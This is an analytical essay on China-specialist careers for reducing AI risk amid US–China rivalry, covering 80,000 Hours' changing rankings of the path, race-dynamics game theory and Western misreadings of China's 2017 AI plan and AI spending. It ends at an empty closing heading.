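# China-focused careers for reducing AI risk during US–China rivalry

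## What a China-focused career for reducing AI risk is

In a China-focused career for reducing AI risk, a China specialist uses knowledge of the country's language, institutions and people to help keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. The feared catastrophes include humans losing control of AI systems, deliberate misuse (such as making biological weapons) and war between states that fear each other's AI. The United States and China lead the world in building AI, so most of the jobs involve both countries. Four examples give a fair idea of the range.

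A think-tank analyst in Washington reads Chinese sources and writes for American officials. Duties in the American Enterprise Institute's *Fall Intern* posting for 2026 include monitoring news on AI, semiconductors and rare earths, researching how China ties its civilian industry to its military, and compiling sources. Senior analysts write reports, brief officials and testify. Government bodies also hire analysts. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Research Assistant/Policy Analyst, Security and Foreign Affairs* posting offers work as "a trusted resource to Congress". Jobs like these exist to serve American security policy, so an analyst who cares about AI catastrophe has to raise it on their own initiative.

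A convener of expert dialogues brings Chinese and Western scientists together in person. The Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit, does this through its International Dialogues on AI Safety, and its advertisement for an events associate mentioned four to eight trips a year. Much of the skill is in the practical details. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) recommends that organisers choose a country on decent terms with both sides, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and hire translators or draw up a glossary of safety terms. It also recommends promising that nobody will report who said what, and splitting the group up when it deadlocks. Afterwards, if the participants are willing, it recommends publishing a readout, which is a short public account of their conclusions.

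A translator of Chinese policy documents decides what English readers see. The Interpret: China team at CSIS, a Washington think tank, considers who published a text, how widely others cite it, and whether it gives the official line or a new argument. *Translation Snapshot* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists a Chinese technical document on generative AI that took five weeks to translate and a draft standard on data labelling that took almost nineteen months. Machine translation has presumably reduced the routine work. ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* gives an example of a machine error, in which "limited evidence" was smoothly rendered as evidence with some limits, when the academic phrase means too little evidence to support the conclusion. That example is several model generations old, but choosing documents and explaining their standing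 look harder to automate than translating the sentences.

A safety researcher in Beijing might work in a university laboratory, at a company, or at an organisation like Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. Yawen Duan managed safety research at Concordia and led its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia published with Shanghai AI Lab. He has since moved to the Safe AI Forum. According to MATS's *Safe AI Forum* page for prospective research fellows, he studies where to set "red lines" for AI systems and how to monitor AI agents after release. The page's criteria for fellows are technical literacy and research experience, and it also lists native or bilingual Chinese and existing contacts in Chinese or Western AI research, a combination few people have.

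### Three ways the work could reduce risk

Much of the case for these jobs comes from *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on careers that do good. It describes three ways to have an effect, though it doesn't separate them quite this clearly.

Better information could lead to better Western decisions. An American official deciding on a chip licence or a negotiating position relies on some belief about what China is doing, and usually cannot read the Chinese documents. For example, CSET translated standards whose titles refer to generative AI "security" or "safety". The texts deal mainly with output the Communist Party finds objectionable, though the technical document behind them also covers algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data. Someone who read only the titles might wrongly think Beijing was regulating against loss of control,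 but it would also be wrong to dismiss the standards as censorship.

Accurate reports on Chinese AI capabilities can also increase risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises an early model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, which found that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely, because players then skimp on safety.

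The work could also help the two countries reach agreements, or at least develop habits of restraint without a treaty. Guest and colleagues describe one way this might happen. Each side may avoid safety measures because it expects the other not to match them, and a public readout in which experts from both countries voice the same worry weakens that expectation. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) cites American and Soviet cooperation on preventing unintended nuclear detonations as a precedent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that competitors still gain from sharing some safety work, such as verification and risk evaluation.

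Finally, a specialist could work inside a Chinese AI developer to make its practices safer, by testing models, running a compliance team or arguing for better standards. 80,000 Hours thinks this works mainly under leaders who already care about the risks, and warns that an employee might instead just speed up AI development.

### Why safety is undersupplied, and how a race starts

All three depend on the claim that countries left to their own incentives will do too little about AI safety. FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* records that Western and Chinese scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 called AI safety a "global public good". In economics, a public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can shut others out of it. Ocean fish are non-excludable but rival, since a fish that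 one boat catches is gone for the next. A stable climate meets both conditions, and so would a low chance of an AI catastrophe.

Suppose a safety measure takes 3 units of resources from the country that adopts it and brings benefits worth 2 units to each of two countries. The total benefit of 4 exceeds the 3 used, but the adopting country gets back only 2. Each country therefore does better by declining, whatever the other does, so it declines and hopes the other will adopt the measure. If both decline, they gain nothing, although each would end up 1 unit ahead if both adopted it.

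This is the free-rider problem, which *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. The paper's authors include a Washington analyst, a convener of dialogues and two members of Concordia AI. The paper adds two complications. First, a country may be large enough to pay for the good by itself. If the measure above were worth 4 to the United States alone, Washington would buy it without any agreement. Second, some safety research also makes AI more capable, so a government may hesitate to share it. The paper also notes that great powers that act alone can still set off a race.

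A race adds an incentive to move fast. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how this affects companies. One firm cuts its safety spending to move faster, which lowers its rivals' chances of winning, so they cut theirs too. The firms end up in roughly the same relative positions, but with more dangerous products. The same process between states is what people mean by race dynamics.

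How bad this gets depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives simple payoffs for a contest to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. The paper's printed table swaps the two mixed outcomes, contradicting its own definition of the game, so the version below follows the definition. Each cell lists the American payoff first, then the Chinese.

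| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by doing the same and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So each side wants to do whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual restraint, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma.

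Let *p* be the probability the US assigns to China holding back. Askell and her co-authors' test is to compare the expected payoffs of holding back and racing. Holding back is worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back therefore has the higher expected payoff when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, which means *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%.

This encouraging result depends on the payoffs chosen. If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival rises from 2 to 9, the required trust rises to 50%. At 10 or more, no amount of trust is enough, and above 10 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing has the higher payoff whatever the other side does. If that payoff stays at 2 but the payoff for holding back while the other side races falls from 0 to −10, the required trust is about 58%.

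Roussel and colleagues try to work out when each kind of game applies. Their model has two states, assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and varies how much the states fear catastrophe compared with losing. Both states race when that fear is low and they are nearly level, and both stop voluntarily when it is very high. Between these extremes, there is one region where both would rather pause together but each worries about pausing alone, and another where the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake. A convener seems most useful in the region where each state worries about pausing alone. Where both would race regardless, better acquaintance won't change much, and a specialist would have to change what the governments believe about the danger. The model can't be used to tell which region the United States and China are in, because nobody has measured the payoffs.

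Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) provide a little evidence on how people behave in such games in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but added to the chance of a setback that affected only that player. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers predicted that the level of risk and players' taste for risk would affect their choices, but they did not find these effects. The best predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one. Falling behind also seemed to make players more likely to choose unsafe development, but that result was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.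 The findings fit the idea that fear of the rival drives a race more than willingness to take risks does, but they are exploratory and come from 338 people whose recklessness could hurt only themselves, so they are weak evidence for any claim about governments.

A specialist's most direct influence is probably on what one side believes about the other. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad. It therefore builds. If a better reading of Chinese policy lowered the 20% estimate to 5%, the United States would abstain by the same reasoning. A better reading could also raise the estimate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the idea that a race is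 already under way has taken hold in the United States. People who can read what Chinese officials write can help determine whether China shares that aim.

### Kinds of diplomacy and the terms of career advice

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track I is between governments, Track 1.5 mixes officials with private experts, and Track II includes only private experts, who speak for themselves even if some know ministers well. The line between officials and private experts is less clear on the Chinese side. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, which affects what they can say and how others hear it. Plenty of contact also happens outside these tracks. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from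 any other pair of countries.

Neglectedness means how few people and resources already go to a problem, and career advisers use it as a sign of how much one more person would add. In 2021, 80,000 Hours guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance and that less than a tenth of them worked on coordination between China and the West. Together, these two guesses imply that fewer than 100 people worked on such coordination.

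Career capital is the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that help a person do good work later. It is slow to build in this path. 80,000 Hours' *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)* suggests that an English speaker needs about 18 months of full-time study to learn Chinese, compared with six for a Western European language, and probably at least a year of living in the country. It adds that living there could rule a person out of some Western government jobs. Personal fit is how well someone is likely to do in a path compared with the other people in it. Good fit for this path means strong Mandarin and English, ease with people from both countries, and good judgement, since a clumsy intervention can do harm. The organisation labels the path "sometimes recommended". It expects the median person in it to have little impact, and bases its case for the path on the chance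 of a very large impact.

These careers take place amid US–China rivalry. The United States imposed its first broad tariffs on Chinese goods in July 2018, and that November its Justice Department began the China Initiative, which came to investigate many researchers. The United States introduced export controls on advanced chips in October 2022. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House and agreed on an AI alert system. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans for another meeting alongside the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18–19 November.

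Almost everyone in this debate agrees that some people should do this work. The dispute is over whether one more able person should choose China over other work on AI risk, and whether the rivalry makes that choice better or worse. An able graduate who could learn Mandarin could also do technical safety research in London or work on AI law in Washington, with fewer years of preparation and less risk of being shut out. Rivalry makes mistrust more harmful and people who can connect the two countries scarcer, which should make a good specialist more valuable. But it also makes agreements harder to reach, contacts more suspect, and expertise easier to use for the race.

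## How 80,000 Hours ranked the path from 2018 to 2026

The recommendation to become a China specialist began with Todd and Tse's *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* (2018). Benjamin Todd, then chief executive of 80,000 Hours, and Brian Tse announced that they had added "China specialists" to the organisation's forthcoming list of priority career paths. Todd's *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* (2023), a retitled later edition, dates the original to 28 February 2018. 80,000 Hours still had the guide online in mid-2026 but had changed some of the wording, so a few of its details may be newer than 2018.

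### The 2018 case for China specialists

Todd and Tse wrote for the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways of doing good. They argued that China mattered to almost every problem the movement cared about. China produced about 30% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, had recently become the largest consumer of factory-farmed meat, and was North Korea's largest trading partner. They thought it was probably third in AI, behind the United States and Britain, and they counted Britain only because DeepMind is based in London.

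80,000 Hours also thought that few people in the West understood China. In 2013, 61,055 students at American colleges were studying Chinese, compared with 197,757 studying French. Organisations in the effective altruism movement wanted advice on China but struggled to find anyone who knew both the country and the movement, or who had contacts among the relevant Chinese experts.

Todd and Tse thought that people with strong quantitative skills would probably do more good in technical AI research or AI strategy, and that the China path suited people with an interest in the country and a humanities background. They suggested that anyone unsure could try a month of study in China. They estimated that conversational Chinese takes 6 to 18 months of full-time study. That would cost roughly $9,000 to $31,000 at the guide's prices for a university course and living costs in Beijing or Shanghai. Written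 Chinese good enough for business takes at least several years, and they were much less sure that it was worth the time.

They aimed for at least 10 people to have good knowledge of the area within a few years, meaning at least three years of studying the relevant topics, living in China, or both. They suggested four people for AI, two for biological risks, two for foreign relations and one for something else, which adds up to nine. To reach the target, they thought 30 or more people could reasonably give the path a serious try, within a network that would grow past 100 people in two years. They seem to have expected most people who tried it to stop before becoming experts.

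These targets were rough guesses, and 80,000 Hours has left them in place. In mid-2026 the page still dated China's 2017 AI plan to "last summer" and included the claim that no Chinese organisations explicitly work on long-term AI safety, although at least one, Concordia AI, now does. The targets are a useful record of what Todd and Tse wanted in 2018, but not a guide to how many specialists the field needs now.

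### The argument against outreach in China

Todd and Tse advised against trying to persuade people in China to become effective altruists, which some readers had assumed was the aim. They worried mainly about lock-in, meaning that a public message is hard to withdraw because articles stay online and first impressions last. 80,000 Hours had already had this problem in Britain and America, where many people thought it mainly recommended earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), despite its repeated denials.

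A mistake in China could do more damage. The government is often wary of independent groups that seek change from below, and Todd and Tse considered blacklisting a nearly irreversible setback for an organisation.

The early translations had also gone badly. The first Chinese version of "effective altruism", 有效利他主义, used a word for altruism that implied great self-sacrifice, and the phrase sounded foreign and rather like a political ideology. One possible translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by a single character from the Chinese name of the video game *Resident Evil*. English materials often urged readers to give to charities in Africa, although giving abroad was much rarer in China. Todd and Tse thought someone with a deep understanding of China would have to write materials from scratch, perhaps quoting the ancient philosopher Mozi on universal concern. Until then, they preferred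 to build a few strong relationships with Chinese experts.

Weighing an irreversible error against a delay that can be ended is sensible for a first attempt, but Todd and Tse did not estimate how much harm a long delay could do. A commenter on *Question about contacting EAs in China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Todd's experience and caution with holding up most translation efforts for many years. The commenter also says Todd lived in China for almost a year and speaks basic conversational Chinese. If so, the movement's most influential adviser on China fell well short of the guide's three-year standard, which fits the guide's claim that expertise was scarce.

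80,000 Hours did not apply the same caution to work on AI risk. Its later AI guide suggests that native Mandarin speakers advise publishers on Chinese editions of English books about AI safety. It cites *Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible* as books whose Chinese editions had such help.

### China compared with other emerging powers

Much of this case would apply to any rising country, and Todd and Tse also considered Russia and India. They left Russia off the priority list because it had a weaker technology industry and a smaller, slower-growing economy. They thought India was less likely than China to shape new technologies, and noted that its many English speakers could already explain the country to outsiders. They still expected expertise in either country to be a very good option for some people.

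80,000 Hours later developed this advice in a separate career review of specialists in emerging powers, dated October 2021, and in a guide to the subject as a skill, dated October 2023. The guide adds Brazil to the comparison. 80,000 Hours now advises most Western citizens not to travel to Russia because of the war in Ukraine, which makes expertise on Russia hard to acquire. People who want to specialise in China face a milder version of the same problem.

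### The 2022 split

On 9 February 2022, 80,000 Hours published a second guide, *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, which covered only AI. Todd then announced on Twitter that this narrower path had joined the organisation's ten most recommended careers. The text of his thread is on upcarta, a site that collects recommended reading, whose *Benjamin Todd* page dates it to 25 March 2022.

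Todd described how the advisers rank careers. They list the most pressing global problems and identify the main bottlenecks to progress on them. They then look for careers that could relieve those bottlenecks and that at least 30 people could pursue. Finally, they rank these careers by impact, assuming everyone fits them equally well.

He wrote that he added the AI path because China had little AI safety research and a good chance of producing the most powerful AI systems of the next 50 years. In the same post, he moved the broader path for China specialists down to "sometimes recommended" without giving a separate reason.

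A good chance over 50 years is compatible with an American lead for the first 20, so the reason supports patiently building a safety field in China better than it supports an urgent push for influence. It also depends on when the decisive systems arrive. If they are only a few years away, someone who hasn't started learning Mandarin will probably be too late to help, however important China turns out to be.

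Todd called the ranking "sketchy" and wrote that personal fit usually matters more. The fourth step sets fit aside, which is a big omission for a path that requires two languages and contacts in two countries. Two people could accept the ranking and still reasonably disagree about where the path belongs for them: a bilingual researcher who already knows people at Tsinghua University could put it first, and an engineer who speaks only English could put it last.

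### Labels that disagree

The rankings are harder to follow after 2022. From December 2023, 80,000 Hours listed 11 priority paths, including the AI path, AI governance, technical safety research, information security and nuclear weapons. These names come second-hand from *Which of these career paths will 80,000 Hours list as the highest-impact*, an August 2024 question on the prediction market Manifold. Also in December 2023, 80,000 Hours updated the broad guide under the label "Recommended", although Todd had announced its move to "sometimes recommended" in 2022.

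In August 2025, 80,000 Hours filed the two paths the other way round in its archive of articles. By June 2026, it had a page called *Top career paths*, with guides to the highest-impact careers it knew of. The table compares these descriptions with the labels on the guides.

| Date and place | AI path | Broad China path |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022, Todd's thread | Top ten | "Sometimes recommended" |
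| December 2023, priority list and page label | One of 11 priority paths | "Recommended" |
| August 2025, site archive | "Top-recommended" | "Sometimes-recommended" |
| 2026, page labels | "Sometimes recommended — personal fit dependent" | "Recommended" |
| June 2026, *Top career paths* | Listed | Not listed |
| November 2026, site menu | Listed | Not listed |

In 2026, 80,000 Hours' menus and lists suggested that it preferred the narrower path to the broad one, while its page labels suggested the opposite. The menus and lists are probably more reliable, because the organisation has revised them more recently than the broad guide. Six of the 24 careers on the June list are tagged "Key bottleneck". The China path isn't one of them, but neither is technical AI safety research, so the missing tag doesn't indicate a low opinion of the path.

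It is unclear when the "Sometimes recommended — personal fit dependent" label first appeared on the AI guide, but it was probably before February 2026, when 80,000 Hours records an update to the guide. 80,000 Hours' *Top-recommended careers* archive still included the path in September 2025. A copy from April 2026 of an older text of the guide, 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, has the label but none of the newer material, so its wording probably predates that update.

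This could mean 80,000 Hours demoted the path around the end of 2025. But the broad guide had one description on its page and another in the archive, and the AI guide may have had the same mismatch for years. The labels also differ less than they seem. A "Recommended" career may be the best option for someone well suited to it, while a "Sometimes recommended" career will be the best option for some people whose fit is especially good.

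### What changed in the 2026 text

The September 2026 version of the AI guide keeps the older text's main argument but gives rather different advice about who should pursue this path. 80,000 Hours previously sorted jobs by nationality. It thought safety research at Chinese companies and universities probably best suited people of Chinese citizenship or heritage, and expected think-tank jobs in China to require Chinese citizenship. The new version replaces this arrangement with a section on whether a person needs to be Chinese. 80,000 Hours now thinks citizenship matters most in jobs close to the Chinese government and usually matters little in coordination work, where a mix of nationalities often helps. It also warns that people with close ties to China face more scrutiny in some American settings, even in jobs that need no security clearance.

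The warning about trade restrictions is also new. Several of the Chinese employers that the guide suggests are on an American list of organisations facing such restrictions, and 80,000 Hours warns that working for one could make it harder to collaborate with American partners later.

The largest change between the two versions concerns harm, though both contain a general warning against acting alone where one person's mistake could set back the whole field. For example, suppose ten people each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a risky approach to a Chinese ministry is a good idea, and any one can go ahead without the others. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Consulting the others first would catch most of these errors.

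The new version is more cautious about company jobs. The older text described safety research inside a Chinese company as a potentially valuable way to encourage safer development. The newer one still does, but warns that such work could speed up AI development and carries "a substantial risk of harm". It similarly warns that policy advisers' jobs may look good for the world while mainly helping the company succeed.

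80,000 Hours also replaced its evidence that people in China care about AI safety. The older text relied on a survey of 49 Chinese AI researchers from early 2020, in which 71% thought the general level of concern in China was moderate and 6% thought it significant. The newer text cites China's 2023 rules on generative AI and a 2025 governance framework that acknowledges the risk of losing control of AI. Official documents are stronger evidence than a small survey, although they don't show how strictly anyone applies them. The guide now has a better case that someone in China would listen, but its warnings about getting involved are also more serious.

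### How many people work on this

In the September text, 80,000 Hours kept its estimate that, as of 2021, only around 100 people worked full-time on coordination between China and the West on AI. Both guesses behind this estimate are upper limits, so the result should be "fewer than 100", but within a paragraph 80,000 Hours changes it to "around 100".

The guess about the share of people working on China comes from a count at two organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Partnership on AI. In October 2021, 3 of their 60 staff, including affiliates and research fellows, worked on China-related topics. That is 5%, or 50 people in a field of 1,000. Even a random sample of 60 with the same result would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 1% to 14%, or 10 to 140 people. This count also misses anyone doing such work at a Chinese institution, because both organisations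 are Western.

80,000 Hours uses this number to argue that the field is neglected. If each doubling of the field produces the same extra progress, one more person adds a third as much in a field of 300 as in a field of 100. The guide reports that more organisations now do this work, so the true figure has probably risen, but nobody has published a newer count.

A small field can also have few jobs. 80,000 Hours is unsure how many full-time China staff the long-term research groups it recommends could hire. If they have few openings, a new applicant may mostly displace someone almost as good.

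### Low median impact, high expected impact

The low median impact that 80,000 Hours expects follows from its view that a large impact requires four conditions:

1. The person is in a position to influence important decisions about AI at the time when someone has to make them.
2. They have the judgement and expertise to influence those decisions for the better.
3. Advanced AI turns out to have major dangers or benefits.
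4. Coordination problems are solvable, but would not get solved anyway.

The guide describes meeting all four as "somewhat unlikely" and gives no probabilities. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chances are 30%, 30%, 60% and 30%. If the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting them all is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.0162, or about 1.6%.

Out of 1,000 people on the path, about 16 would have a large impact, and the rest, including the median person, would have little. Suppose that each success is worth 1,000 units of good, each failure is worth nothing, and a safer career would reliably produce 10 units. The China path then has an expected value of 16.2 units, so it is better on average even though more than 98% of those who try it achieve nothing. If a success is worth only 500 units, the expected value falls to 8.1 and the safer career is better. The two are equal when a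 success is worth about 617 units, and nobody knows the real value of a success well enough to say whether it is above or below that.

Failures can also do harm. Someone could meet every condition except the second, and so have influence over important decisions without the judgement to use it well. On the same numbers, the chance of this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 3.8%, more than twice the chance of success. Some of these people would have no real effect, and others would make things worse. If about a third of the group each did 500 units of harm, the China path would no longer beat the safer career. 80,000 Hours therefore has good reason to put so much weight on judgement.

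The assumption of independence is doubtful. People with good judgement are probably more likely to reach influential positions. If 60% of those who get there have the required judgement, instead of 30%, the chance of success doubles to about 3.2%. Meeting the third condition may also make the fourth less likely, because the more powerful AI becomes, the more a country gains by staying ahead and the less it wants to agree to limits. If coordination has only a 10% chance of meeting the fourth condition when AI matters that much, the original 1.6% falls to about 0.5%. With both adjustments, it is about 1.1%. If nothing is known about how the conditions are related, the four starting numbers allow a chance of success anywhere from zero to 30%.

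These odds make the China path look worse than it should next to other careers in AI risk. 80,000 Hours says the first two conditions also apply to careers in American AI policy, and the third to nearly all work on AI risk. Only the fourth is specific to coordination with China. For an American graduate choosing between the two policy careers, the main questions are which is more likely to get them into a useful position, and whether coordination with China is more solvable than the domestic problem they would otherwise work on.

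80,000 Hours also recommends the path for its backup options, since many employers in research, journalism and business want people who understand China. Government is a less reliable backup because time in China can count against an applicant.

### Whether rivalry changed the rank

Relations between the United States and China worsened through most of this period, but the published reasons do not show that this moved the path up or down. Todd's explanation in 2022 was the shortage of safety research in China and the chance that leading systems would come from there. The AI path joined the top ten almost four years after the first broad tariffs, and it was a priority path in December 2023, more than a year after the first controls on advanced chips. The February 2022 guide already had a section presenting international politics as an argument against the path, so 80,000 Hours knew of the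 problem when it ranked the path highly.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours changed its strategy for another reason, announcing that it would focus on helping the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do) go well. That might explain why the broad China path is missing from its current lists, but it would not explain a lower label for a path about AI.

Rivalry has changed 80,000 Hours' advice to people considering the path, which now includes passages on trade restrictions and scrutiny. It is harder to say whether rivalry should also change the path's rank, because it affects the fourth condition in two opposing ways. Suppose there is a 50% chance that coordination is solvable and, if it is, a 60% chance that it would not happen without extra help. Multiplying these gives the 30% used above. Worse relations might cut the first chance to 30% but raise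 the second to 90%, since fewer officials would be working on the problem unprompted. The result would be 27%, almost the same as before. Rivalry could therefore make a coordination career feel much harder without changing its expected value much, unless it also shut the specialist out of decision-making.

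## Western misreadings of Chinese AI policy and the case for specialists

Specialists can improve Western decisions only if Western readers misunderstand China in ways specialists could correct. The best-known example concerns the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017.

### The 2017 plan and its readers

Creemers, Webster and colleagues published an English translation of the plan 12 days later (*Full Translation*, 2017). The plan sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. That November, Eric Schmidt went through the timetable at a security conference. He was then executive chairman of Google's parent company and chaired a Pentagon advisory board. The table compares the plan's wording with his, as quoted in Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017).

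| Year | Goal in the plan | Schmidt's version |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | China's AI is "in step with globally advanced levels" | "they will have caught up" |
| 2025 | "some technologies and applications achieve a world-leading level" | "they will be better than us" |
| 2030 | China is "the world's primary AI innovation center" | "they will dominate the industries" |

Schmidt summarized the plan's 2020 goal fairly, but for 2025 he overstated a hope of leading in some technologies as overall superiority. His own forecast was milder, assuming that the American lead would last another five years and that China would then catch up very quickly. He was probably reciting the plan when he gave the earlier dates, but Defense One's headline presented 2025 as his own prediction.

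Other writers made the same mistake. CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a commentary from a Washington think tank, said China had announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2025. An early analysis at the Council on Foreign Relations also said the industry would become a "world leader" by then. The Washington Examiner's *Google*, a report on Schmidt's talk, attributed the ambition to China's military. Schmidt and CNAS could have checked a full English text that had been online for at least three months, so the language barrier doesn't explain their errors.

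The alarm was also useful to people who wanted something from Washington, such as Schmidt, who was asking for more money for basic research and easier immigration for scientists. Fortune (2020) later wrote that he and some politicians seemed to be stoking fear of China to get more federal funding for AI, and noted that he had invested in AI start-ups.

A bigger misunderstanding was about what kind of document the AI plan was. Matt Sheehan's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (MacroPolo, 2018) calls it a wish list. It has a similar form to the plan for China's high-speed railways, which central officials drew up and state-owned companies mostly carried out, but Beijing was relying on private companies to do most of the work on AI. In English, the headline goals take up 530 words and the list of tasks 6,704, with entries ranging from swarm intelligence to smart fisheries. Local officials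 who want promotion pick items they can deliver and pay for them with subsidies and public contracts. A police branch in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan (about $437,000) on software for tracking people, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund. Sheehan expected a lot of waste. He treated chips and military projects as exceptions, where Beijing gives more direct orders.

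The translators' analysis, DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, had already described the plan as "not a moonshot". Later events fit this reading, as more than 20 provinces had issued at least 30 AI policies by the end of 2018, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation.

The plan still gives cause for concern. The State Council wanted a first-mover advantage in AI, described the technology as a new focus of international competition, and called for civilian and military researchers to share their results. In the same document, it admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Quoting only one of these passages could make China look either unstoppable or hopelessly behind.

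### Ding's corrections and the one-way flow of translation

Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, was a researcher at Oxford when the plan came out. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), he set out to correct four beliefs about the plan.

Ding disputed the belief that China's AI planning began with the plan. He pointed out that Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier, and that the central government had already made AI one of its 16 science "megaprojects". He also disputed the belief that Beijing directs everything, describing ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments that pursued their own interests under central guidance. He rejected a third belief, that nobody in China was discussing AI safety, citing a book from Tencent's research institute that called for "strong regulations".

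Fourth, Ding disputed the belief that China was winning. He built an index of each country's share of the world's AI capability from measures of hardware, data, research and commercial activity. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China led only in data, which would have to count for more than four times as much as each of the other factors for the two countries to tie. Ding called the index a first cut, and it describes only 2018. Chinese developers have since come much closer to the frontier. Schmidt's forecast that China would catch up quickly now looks more accurate than his account of the plan.

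A year later, Ding (2019) wrote in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* that Chinese outlets translated and analysed big Western AI stories within a day or two, but few Westerners read what Chinese writers published. One Chinese essay, based on interviews with Tencent insiders, reported that the company's departments hoarded their customer data and that "pitifully few" of its engineers worked solely on improving algorithms. An American who had read only about the size of China's tech giants would have missed that. In 2022 Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk guessed that only about 30 people at think tanks and research firms worked on Chinese technology.

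Western writing on AI still reaches Chinese readers quickly, but with gaps. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) covers 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays about advanced AI. One popular account summarised an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, the day after he published it. All four essays discuss US–China competition at length, but only 43% of the Chinese sources mentioned it. A financial news outlet translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Chinese readers therefore know the Western arguments about AI risk fairly well, but may know much less about the role China plays in them.

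### Estimates of Chinese state spending

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She didn't say that this was government money or research spending, and didn't publish her method. One commentary nevertheless compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research and development in its 2020 financial year.

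Acharya and Arnold (2019) made their own estimate in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, written for CSET, the Georgetown research centre. They started from the Chinese finance ministry's accounts for 2018 and estimated how much of each category went to AI. For basic research, they searched grant descriptions for AI terms. For applied work, they went through 594 projects in government funding calls, of which 22 met a strict definition of AI and 85 met a loose one. Their estimate for military research was mostly guesswork. They treated all the science spending that the ministry had left unexplained as military, and assumed that 60% of it went to research.

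| Category | Total (billion yuan) | Assumed AI share | AI spending (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Military research | up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| All | | | 13.5–57.5 |

The total comes to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold had very little confidence in the exact figures and asked readers to rely only on the order of magnitude. They were much more confident that the government was not spending tens of billions a year on AI research.

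Later studies of Chinese AI spending reached differing conclusions. Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), at the Institute for Defense Analyses, examined four Chinese funding programmes. They found only $138 million that might be comparable with American spending, according to CSET, and doubted that anyone had shown such comparisons to be credible. But the South China Morning Post reported that CSET researchers who studied Chinese military contracts thought China's military might be spending at least as much on AI as America's.

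Much of the confusion comes from spending figures that measure different things. The Daily Star's *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* cites an estimate that capital spending on AI in China, including by private companies, might reach $98 billion in 2025. That is more than Jamieson's $70 billion and about a fifth of the figure expected for the United States. Someone could quote either the $8.4 billion or the $98 billion accurately and still mislead people who don't know what it measures.

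### The belief that China ignores AI safety

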